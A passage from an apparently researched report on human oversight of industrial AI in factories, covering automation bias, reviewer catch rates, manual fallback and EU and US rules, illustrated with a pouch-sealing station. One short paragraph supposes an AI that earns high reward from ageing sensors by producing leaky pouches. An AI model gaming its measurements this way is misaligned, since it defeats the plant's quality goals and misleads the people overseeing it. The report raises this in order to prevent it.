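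| Stage | APC | ENEOS Materials |
|---|---|---|
| The software only calculates | 1970s: simulations lasting hours informed engineers | From August 2020: the AI learned on a simulator |
| It recommends and operators act | Mid-1980s to early 1990s: most operators overrode it at first | Before January 2022: operators typed in its valve settings |
| It acts within narrow limits | 1990s: direct changes, but models drifted and needed upkeep | January–February 2022: two valves for 35 days |
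| It acts routinely under supervision | 2000s onward: thousands of units run day and night | From March 2023: formal adoption |

ENEOS Materials went through all four stages in less than three years, but only for a single column, and it benefited from trust and equipment built up over decades of APC. According to itotinsider, most industrial AI is still at the first stage, and some has reached the second.

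The stages can also work outside chemical plants. TwinThread's models first recommended changes to how Hill's Pet Food started its production runs, and later made adjustments themselves. Product quality became more consistent and the company wasted less material, even though its operators' average length of service had halved. TwinThread paid for the article, so these results need independent confirmation. But they suggest that a manufacturer may start with assistance because it wants autonomous control later, which a survey of current preferences alone would miss.

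The sealing station already has limits on setpoints, a separate cut-out and an operator who can switch back to a fixed setpoint. But it can't reliably measure seal quality. An AI that learned from the ageing sensor and the camera could earn a high reward for making leaky pouches, so the plant would have to improve those measurements before letting it control the jaws.

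## Whether the person in the loop catches the AI's mistakes

A plant owner who keeps people in charge of every change relies on them to notice when the AI is wrong. Suppose 2% of an AI's proposed settings for the sealing jaws are wrong. If the operator catches 80% of the mistakes, wrong settings get through in 0.4% of proposals. If the operator comes to rely on the AI and catches only 30%, that rises to 1.4%, even with a human still in the loop.

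A more accurate AI might not help much if it makes the operator less careful. If the AI made mistakes in 0.5% of its proposals and the operator caught 30% of them, 0.35% of proposals would contain uncaught mistakes, only slightly less than the 0.4% with a less accurate AI and a careful operator.

Reviewers can also reject good proposals. If *p* and *d* are again the AI's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate, and *f* is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then

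share of wrong decisions = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If the AI gets 2% of settings wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those mistakes, the reviewer adds more mistakes than they remove once they reject more than about 1.6% of the good settings. Rejecting a good setting may do less harm than accepting a bad one, so some plants could tolerate that. Experiments suggest that people catch most mistakes when the evidence is in front of them, and far fewer when they have to look for it.

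### Inspecting circuit boards with and without heatmaps

The most realistic test took place in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked workers to approve or reject 200 images of printed circuit boards within 35 minutes. Defects such as missing or wrong components appeared in 28 of the images. Every worker had a picture of a good board for comparison and an AI score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the AI suspected a defect.

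The results cover 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience, who made 9,600 assessments in total. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The last row is calculated from the published rates.

| | AI alone | Workers with the score only | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
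| Defective boards found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Mistakes in 200 images | 5 | About 13 | About 3 |

The heatmaps cut the median error rate by four-fifths and the average by about two-thirds. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without a heatmap.

At this factory, skilled workers who saw only the AI's score, with no explanation, inspected less accurately than the AI would have alone. They caught most of its roughly five mistakes but wrongly overruled it on about 13 other images.

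With heatmaps, 73% of the workers outperformed the AI, but on average they found almost exactly the same share of defects. Their advantage came from approving good boards that the AI had flagged. The averages imply that they spotted nearly all of the defects the AI had missed, but approved about two of the 26 it had correctly flagged. A manufacturer that mainly wants to keep defective boards from customers might do better to reject every board that either the AI or the worker flags. On these figures, that rule would catch nearly every defect and waste about four good boards in 200, provided workers were just as careful under it.

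The experiment collected 9,600 assessments, but the evidence on whether workers catch the AI's mistakes comes from only about five boards. Defects appeared in 14% of images, much more often than in normal production, which probably kept workers alert. Senoner and colleagues excluded six workers who ran out of time and two who approved every board, though the results held when they were included. No group inspected the boards without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the AI helped.

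The researchers repeated the test with people recruited online, with no experience of the work, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. In a similar experiment with 113 radiologists, heatmaps raised it by 4.7 points. But the radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 51% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 58% for those without. They did better overall because they followed its correct verdicts more often. Heatmaps had the same effect on the factory workers, but also helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes.

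### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Highlighting a supposed fault can mislead people even when the AI's verdict is right. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested this in two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants looked at images of chocolate moulds and decided whether any bars were faulty. They always knew the AI's verdict, and for half of each experiment they also saw a box around the supposed fault. The researchers simulated the AI too, so they could place the boxes by hand and control when the boxes were wrong.

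The boxes made people faster, and they reduced errors when the AI had detected a fault and the box was in the right place. When the AI had correctly reported a fault but the box was around an intact bar, people did worse than with no box at all. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often, although individuals differed a lot.

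An AI may correctly flag a pouch with a gap at the right end of its seal but highlight a harmless wrinkle on the left. The operator may then pull at the wrinkle, find that the seal holds there, and put the pouch back on the belt. Müller and colleagues cite a similar effect in mammography, where marks on healthy tissue led readers to pass images as healthy when they contained cancer. They also cite research in which complete circles around suspected tumours helped people find tumours inside the circle but made them worse at finding tumours outside it. The clearest highlights may therefore mislead people the most when they are wrong.

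These results are compatible with the Siemens experiment if the heatmaps there usually pointed to the right place. A plant can't tell from the accuracy of the AI's verdicts alone whether its own heatmaps do. It can check before giving them to operators by running products with known defects past the camera and counting how often the highlight covers the defect.

### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where they act on wrong advice. The bias matters particularly for troubleshooting assistants, because checking a diagnosis takes more effort than looking at a seal that an inspection system has highlighted.

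Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied whether people catch a decision aid's mistakes, using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but valves could stick or leak and sensors could fail. Participants had to identify each fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. They could verify most of the aid's diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had other tasks, much as an operator would.

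In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked either without help or with one of three aids. The simplest aid gave only a diagnosis. Another also listed what to do, and the most automated one carried out the whole repair plan once the participant confirmed it. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but automation bias appeared at all three levels of automation.

This result suggests that manufacturers cannot keep people from accepting wrong diagnoses just by choosing an assistant over a more automated system. Other evidence is less clear. Manzey and colleagues describe a study of pilots in which bad information did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only described the icing on the aircraft. People may be more tempted to follow a recommendation than a description, at least for some tasks.

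The share of people who accept a wrong diagnosis also varies widely, from 21% in one earlier experiment with a similar simulation to 75% in another. Most of those who accepted it had not checked the readings properly, and only a minority of the participants who made all the necessary checks still accepted it. This suggests that the main problem is getting people to check the readings.

But looking at a reading does not always help. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs of three causes of commission errors: some participants made too few checks, some saw a reading that contradicted the aid but discounted it, and others looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in. An operator could likewise measure 143 °C at the jaws and decide that the thermometer was faulty, or type the number into a form without comparing it with the 150 °C on the screen. Software could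 make that comparison and prompt the operator to explain the difference.

The participants in these experiments were not experienced plant operators, and the aids were not LLMs, so a plant should not use the percentages directly in its calculations. They are still a good reason not to assume that a trained person will catch most wrong advice.

### Watching a process that rarely goes wrong

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are poor at monitoring reliable machines. According to vigilance studies, even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. If the AI at the sealing station made one proposal an hour and 2% were wrong, the operator would see a wrong one about once every six shifts. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013)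 also notes that operators sometimes over-rely on automation because it worked properly for a long time before its first failure.

Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can do much of the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which the ageing sensor at the sealing station does not do.

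Checking the computer's reasoning may be impossible. Companies often automate a decision because a computer can consider more information than a person can, and do it faster. The person then cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. At Yokkaichi, the AI moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of, so they could judge whether it was right from the liquid level, but not from the valve movements alone.

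Bainbridge also argued that automation makes people lose the skills they need to take over. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and will probably have to take over when a fault has made the process harder to control. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. In manual plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly has to take over from an AI doesn't have that time.

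The life-support experiment supports part of this argument. Participants had trouble returning to manual control after using the most automated aid, even though they had used it for far less time than an operator in a real plant would. The longer-term danger is that new operators never learn manual control. The first operators to supervise the AI at Yokkaichi had adjusted the valves by hand before it arrived, but people hired since 2022 may have had little chance to do so.

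Some operators do not want to become monitors. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Those operators kept their skills, but the plant presumably lost some of the benefit of its automation.

### Approving an AI agent's steps

LLM agents give a reviewer much more to check than a single setting or diagnosis. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that good supervision requires. Agents often ask for permission, and users who approve many requests in a row develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. People are also more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own.

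A review of existing research describes how AI users replace checking with shortcuts. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Chatbot users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. A link to an outdated manual could mislead a factory operator in the same way.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position, and some of their evidence is programmers' own accounts of their work. A technician has some advantages over those programmers, such as being able to hold a thermometer against the jaws. But too many approval requests would probably cause the same problem in a factory. If an agent investigated a weak seal in twenty steps and asked for approval at each one, the operator might approve nineteen harmless data queries before reaching the step that changes the temperature. If the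 agent had standing permission to read data, the operator would only have to decide on the temperature change.

### Whether people could run the plant themselves

A reviewer who rejects the AI's proposal, or switches the AI off, needs another way to run the process. SANS (2026), which sells cybersecurity training, asked in its *State of ICS/OT Security Survey* about the harder case of losing the distributed control system (DCS) or similar central control. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners surveyed said people could then keep their critical processes producing safely by hand for over two days. About a third (34%) thought they could partly manage this, while 40% did not know.

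Far more than 15% of plants could probably manage without AI. If the AI at Yokkaichi failed, the operators would still have their DCS, and if the AI at the sealing station failed, the PLC would still hold the jaws at a fixed setpoint. The 40% who did not know are more worrying, since their answer suggests that many plants have never tried to run by hand for that long.

Senior executives were more confident than the practitioners. In a separate survey, every security leader who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised, and 62% expected it to continue for a time on manual controls. Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not say how many leaders took part. Seven vendors sponsored the research, and several of them sell tools for monitoring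 industrial networks.

In 2023, SANS reported that 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running manually or at reduced capacity during a cyber incident. A plan to run at half speed for an afternoon would count towards the 56% but not the 15%, so manual capability has not necessarily dropped sharply since then.

Manual operation also depends on very few people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of practitioners said that losing one or two key individuals would delay their response or put it at severe risk. Yet leaders said that only 58% of their incident exercises required the attendance of plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to run the process by hand, compared with 83% for office IT security, Zorz reports.

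### Designing a better check

Researchers have tested some ways of improving human review more directly than others. The table lists six and shows how the packaging plant might use them.

| Design choice | At the sealing station | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible evidence | Show the suspect part of the seal next to a good one | Tested with factory workers by Senoner and colleagues; harmful when misplaced in Müller and colleagues' experiments |
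| Judgement before the AI's answer | The operator names a likely cause first | Related designs reduced overreliance in a 2021 study |
| Seeded test errors | Software adds a few deliberately wrong proposals | Tested in training for simulated process control, with mixed results |
| Time to decide | The old setpoint stays until the operator has measured the jaws | Not isolated in the experiments above |
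| Authority to stop | The operator can refuse a change without asking a manager | Not isolated in the experiments above; operators at Yokkaichi were unsure whether they had it |
| Practice without AI | The operator regularly chooses the setpoint unaided | Bainbridge proposed it; Manzey and colleagues measured the problem it addresses |

Visible evidence helps the operator most when the AI did not rely on it. If the AI based a proposed setting on readings from an ageing sensor, checking the setting against that sensor would not reveal the error. The operator would have a better chance of spotting it by using a separate thermometer or pulling on the seal.

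Asking for the operator's judgement before showing the AI's answer should reduce the answer's influence. Senoner and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reported that designs that make people think before they accept an answer, called "cognitive forcing", can reduce overreliance. But if operators do the whole task themselves, the AI saves little work. Bainbridge describes a study in which people performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

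A compromise is to have the operator judge a sample independently. Each shift, the operator could inspect 25 pouches the detector had flagged, mixed with 25 it had passed, without knowing which were which. This would measure how often the operator clears bad pouches or rejects good ones.

Seeding errors is the most direct way to measure how often a reviewer catches rare mistakes. If the operator approved a seeded proposal, software would have to block it before it reached the PLC. If the operator caught 24 of 30 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. That interval is narrow enough to rule out a catch rate of 30%, but too wide to distinguish 80% from 90%.

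The estimate would probably be too high, because the test makes errors more common. If an AI makes a real error every six shifts, adding one seeded error per shift would expose the operator to about seven times as many. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A plant could use fewer seeded errors and reveal each one straight afterwards. Keeping the results out of performance reviews would also help, given how operators at the detergent factories felt about surveillance.

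The type of seeded error matters as well. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process. Some experienced faults that the automated aid failed to report, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later made fewer omission errors but were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. A plant would therefore need to seed wrong proposals as well as missed faults. Each seeded error also needs a clear right answer, which is hard to provide for the subjective judgements Müller and Knoll discuss in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, such as whether an imperfect piece of food still looks edible.

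Time and authority matter only if the process can wait. Bainbridge argued that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. At the sealing station, where ordinary setpoint changes are not urgent, keeping the old setting until the operator approves a new one would remove the pressure to decide quickly.

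Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process manually for a short period in each shift to preserve their skill. Half an hour in an eight-hour shift would cost a plant about 6% of what the AI saves, assuming it saves the same amount every hour. Where manual control is too risky, operators can use a simulator. A very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most such training, because they so rarely deal with a real fault.

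## What safety, quality and security rules require

Few rules require a person to approve each change an AI makes in a factory. The strictest ones cover AI whose failure could injure someone or affect a medicine. As of early December 2026, most of these were still drafts or had not yet taken effect.

Manufacturers' preference for copilots is also older than some of the rules. Rootstock Software's survey of that preference ended before regulators proposed AI rules for making medicines, and a year before CISA and its partner agencies published their guidance on AI in operational technology. The survey covered no countries in the European Union (EU), and EU law matters to manufacturers elsewhere mainly if they export to the EU.

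### Voluntary advice for critical infrastructure

CISA's guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and chemical plants, is voluntary. The US government also counts food production as critical infrastructure, so the owner of a food-packing line might reasonably follow the guidance.

Its firmest warning is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT, because AI may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. An LLM may still help a technician find out why seals are weak, but it shouldn't decide whether the jaws are safe to touch. A technician who makes that decision can still create unsafe conditions by acting on false information.

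The agencies advise plant owners to limit what AI does without a human in the loop when it directly influences control, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where an AI changes the control logic itself, a person should be brought in in cases such as when a safety threshold is crossed or a separate sensor gives a conflicting reading. At the sealing station, the AI might move the setpoint between 148 and 152 °C by itself, but wait for approval outside that range or whenever two thermometers gave conflicting readings. The operator would then review far fewer proposals, and those would be the ones most likely to matter.

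Plants should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they do. For example, the PLC could go back to a fixed 150 °C. That would deal with a faulty AI but not with the ageing sensor, so it is just as important to follow the agencies' advice to train operators to check AI outputs with other instruments and their own senses. The agencies also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity, so that an investigator can tell whether the AI or the operator changed the setpoint.

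Some of the security advice makes assistance and error detection easier to adopt than control. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the operational technology (OT) network without giving the AI persistent access to it. A troubleshooting assistant or a fault detector can work with exported data, but a controller has to send commands back into the network.

### Static models for critical work on medicines

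Medicine manufacturers face a much more specific proposal. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicine inspectorates, began consulting on an addition to the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft, *Annex 22*, covers trained models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

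Only static models with deterministic outputs would be acceptable in critical applications. A static model does not keep learning while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Generative AI, including LLMs, would be limited to non-critical applications, where qualified staff would be responsible for making sure its outputs suit their purpose.

If the pouches at the sealing station contained a medicine, the rules could allow a model with frozen weights to inspect the seals, but not one that kept learning while it controlled the temperature. An LLM could help a technician find a page in a manual, as long as this had no direct impact on the product, but it could not decide whether to release a batch.

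The draft appears to exclude LLMs because their answers vary. Engineers can remove that variation, as Thinking Machines Lab did, but the draft excludes LLMs by name, so even a repeatable one would apparently be unacceptable. Determinism makes a model easier to test and audit, but the plant still has to find out how often its answers are right.

The draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 95% of bad seals, the plant has to know that figure and show that the model misses no more than 5%. To show this with 95% confidence, the plant would need to test the model on at least 59 defective pouches, even if it missed none, because a model that misses 5% would catch all 59 with a probability of just under 0.05 (0.95⁵⁹).

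The draft also calls for enough test data in each subgroup, such as each type of defect. The sealing station makes about 50 bad seals per shift, so examples of common defects would be easy to collect. But a defect that made up 1% of them would appear about once every two shifts, and collecting 59 examples would take about 118 shifts. The plant could make defective seals on purpose, though it would have to show that they resembled real ones.

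Other clauses require the plant to keep test data away from the people who train the model and to review which features led to each decision, using heatmaps where suitable. The plant should consider letting the model label a case "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Once the model is in use, the plant must watch for changes such as deteriorating lighting and justify any decision not to retest after a change.

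### The reviewer as part of the process

Under the draft, a company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. For critical processes, this may mean checking every output. A plant could show that its reviewers catch mistakes by deliberately adding errors for them to find.

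Reviewers who check every AI output can still miss a pattern across them. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used AI to classify the severity of departures from its manufacturing procedures. A quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari's team compared several months of results, they found the AI had rated every event at one packaging site as medium or low risk, although some should have been high.

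The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile" that people at the packaging site did not use. A reviewer who saw one report at a time was unlikely to notice this. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on. Bhandari sells compliance advice and does not name the client, but his example shows why a plant should review trends as well as individual decisions.

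### What the drug industry wants changed

In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked regulators to allow generative, probabilistic and continually learning models in critical applications if companies can justify and control them. It argued that sorting applications into critical and non-critical is too crude because risk is a matter of degree. It also complained that the draft does not explain what "direct impact" means, which could lead cautious companies to apply the strictest rules to everything.

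ISPE also opposed the clause about checking every output. It suggested that software could detect unusual results and refer only those to experts. Bhandari's example partly supports this, because the mistake became visible only when people looked at many results together. But the software would have to check for the right pattern, and if a model confidently labels everything from one site as low risk, its results might not seem unusual.

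A related objection is that people are not deterministic either. Klimas asks in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, a post on the society's blog, whether AI has to meet the same standard as people. The question is fair, since two inspectors may disagree about the same seal. But a company can copy one model to every site, so a flaw in it can spread much further than one inspector's bad habit.

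*European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many of those who commented opposed a categorical ban on technologies such as LLMs. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has taken the objections seriously. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group would consider whether to judge a model by its impact and the available safeguards instead of by whether it is deterministic.

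The agency held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In its announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked experts what human oversight would still be necessary if software guardrails checked an AI's outputs. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI under any combination of guardrails and oversight. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) listed speakers from industry associations for all six topics on the first day, which was open. The drafting group was to review the experts' contributions in private on the second day.

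The final version may therefore be more permissive than the draft. The inspectors planned to send it to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). Pharmaceutical Online reported that in early November the text was still a consultation draft, with about 1,300 comments.

### AI that protects people from machines

EU machinery law is mainly about preventing injuries. Suppose the sealing station had a camera and a trained model that stopped the jaws whenever a hand came near. If the model failed to recognise a hand in a dark glove, an operator could lose a finger. If the model that inspects seals fails, it can only let bad pouches through. Machinery law therefore treats the two models very differently, although both are detectors.

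The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation mostly binds companies that sell machines, but a plant owner can take on the same duties by modifying a machine in a way that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protection.

The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whereas manufacturers can certify many other parts of a machine themselves. There is some doubt about whether "self-evolving" covers a model that learned from data but stays the same in use. If it does not, a hand detector could avoid this assessment as long as its developer stopped training it before sale.

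Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, and the system must record data about safety decisions, which the manufacturer may have to show to the authorities. These rules do not require a person to approve each movement, and a hand detector would be useless if someone had to approve stopping the jaws.

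### What the AI Act means by human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. How much of this is required depends on the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

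A human on the loop can satisfy Article 14. The article specifically requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to do so. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi could in principle comply without operators approving each valve movement, provided they understood the controller and knew they were allowed to stop it.

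Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on AI. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because a warning in a manual might help a company show that it had addressed the bias, but the experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that practice with failures would better help operators notice what the AI misses.

The power to override safety systems needs limits. If an operator could dismiss the hand detector with one tap, human oversight would make the machine more dangerous. Letting anyone stop the jaws but requiring a separate procedure to restart them would avoid this.

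### One law for machines instead of two

Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to machines indirectly. A hand detector was originally due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. It requires the Commission to add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

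The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to do so through a delegated act, a kind of law it can adopt without repeating the full legislative process. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations without removing them. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding requirements for machinery.

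The main argument for the change is that one machine should not need two assessments. Without the change, the maker of the hand detector might have had to show that the model complied with the AI Act, and then that the whole sealing station, including the model, complied with the Machinery Regulation. Different authorities might also have interpreted similar requirements differently.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) disagrees, arguing in Social Europe that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication and that the change leaves workers with weaker protection until the new rules are ready. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. ETUC also argues that standards alone do not solve the problem because they cannot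 create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

The temporary gap may be smaller than it appears. The same regulation delayed the high-risk rules for AI embedded in other products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, so machinery would probably have had no binding high-risk rules before then even if it had stayed under the AI Act. The move itself would leave a gap if the Commission missed its deadline, gave manufacturers extra time to comply, or left out some of the requirements.

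The Machinery Regulation has rules on self-evolving behaviour, so the confederation also overstates its case when it says the regulation has no equivalent obligations specific to AI. But those rules are much less detailed than the AI Act's on matters such as training data. The records they require are meant for authorities checking whether a machine complies, so the forklift driver might never see them. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, notes that the machinery amendment was long contentious and came at short notice.

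### Safety standards for AI

Manufacturers usually show that a safety function is good enough by following technical standards, but these give little guidance on trained models. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above, but this advice covers only a narrow use of AI and long predates today's models. CISA says that international AI standards are mostly designed for office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that OT requires.

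The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods to show that it is safe, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. The report also distinguishes between AI that makes safety decisions automatically, AI that only informs them, and AI kept separate from the plant's safety functions.

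A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a company cannot get certified by following it. ISO and IEC have therefore been working on a more detailed specification, TS 22440. Until there are accepted methods for trained models, the easiest solution is usually to keep the AI out of the safety function. At the sealing station, a light curtain could protect the operator's hands by stopping the jaws when something breaks a beam. A camera could warn when a hand gets close, and the light curtain would still work if the camera missed it.

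### Who pays when the AI is wrong

A manufacturer might keep a person in the loop partly so that someone is responsible for mistakes. In the EU, this protects AI developers less than they might expect, because the new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. A developer can therefore be liable for injuries that defective AI causes, even if nobody proves negligence. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

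Under the directive, a company's liability to an injured person does not shrink because someone else's act also contributed to the harm. If a supervisor approved a bad AI setting and the jaws burned another worker, the developer could still have to pay compensation, though the amount may be lower if the injured worker was also at fault. When the AI is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its link to the injury if the claimant shows that it is likely.

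If an AI ruined 900 pouches, the directive would not help the plant owner, because it compensates individuals and does not cover damage to property used only for work. The owner would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims based on negligence still depend mostly on national law.

For most production mistakes, the contract with the supplier therefore matters more than any law about AI. CISA advises plant owners to require that suppliers give details of the AI in their products, tell owners if they learn that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and let owners switch AI features off. A plant could also ask the supplier to cover losses from wrong settings. A supplier confident that its AI rarely makes errors would have less reason to refuse.

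### Why most assistants escape the strictest rules

The 2026 changes also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. According to the European Parliament, AI that only assists users or optimises performance will not automatically count as high-risk if its failure poses no danger to health or safety. An assistant that suggests checking the jaw temperature with a thermometer would normally be exempt. An AI that changed the jaw temperature by itself might be exempt too, if its mistakes could only ruin pouches.

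The table shows how the main texts would affect each use at a plant like this one.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Assistance | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | LLMs should not make safety decisions | Compare false alarms with the number of real faults | Limit control without a human in the loop; keep a non-AI fallback |
| Draft Annex 22 | Draft as of early November; medicines only | LLMs only in non-critical uses, with qualified staff responsible | Static and deterministic in critical uses; at least as good as what it replaces | The same limits where control directly affects the product |
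| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Normally outside the AI rules | Covers detecting hands, not ordinary seal inspection | Self-evolving control must stay within set limits and remain correctable |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk rules due in December 2027 and August 2028; for machinery, through the delegated act | Normally outside | Relevant where a missed detection could hurt someone | Relevant where a wrong action could hurt someone |

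The requirements of the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation depend much more on what happens when the AI fails than on whether a person approves its output. Outside medicines, a plant owner who asks an operator to approve every change in jaw temperature is therefore mostly making a business decision. The ETUC worries that an even narrower definition of a safety component could exempt systems such as the forklift's brakes. Although the brakes only assist the driver, the current wording should still cover them because their failure would endanger people.

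An assistant can also count as high-risk without controlling a machine. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, and the rules for that list apply from 2 December 2027. If managers at the detergent factories had used the assistant's location data to rate operators, Article 14 could have applied to the system, even though it only gave advice about faults.
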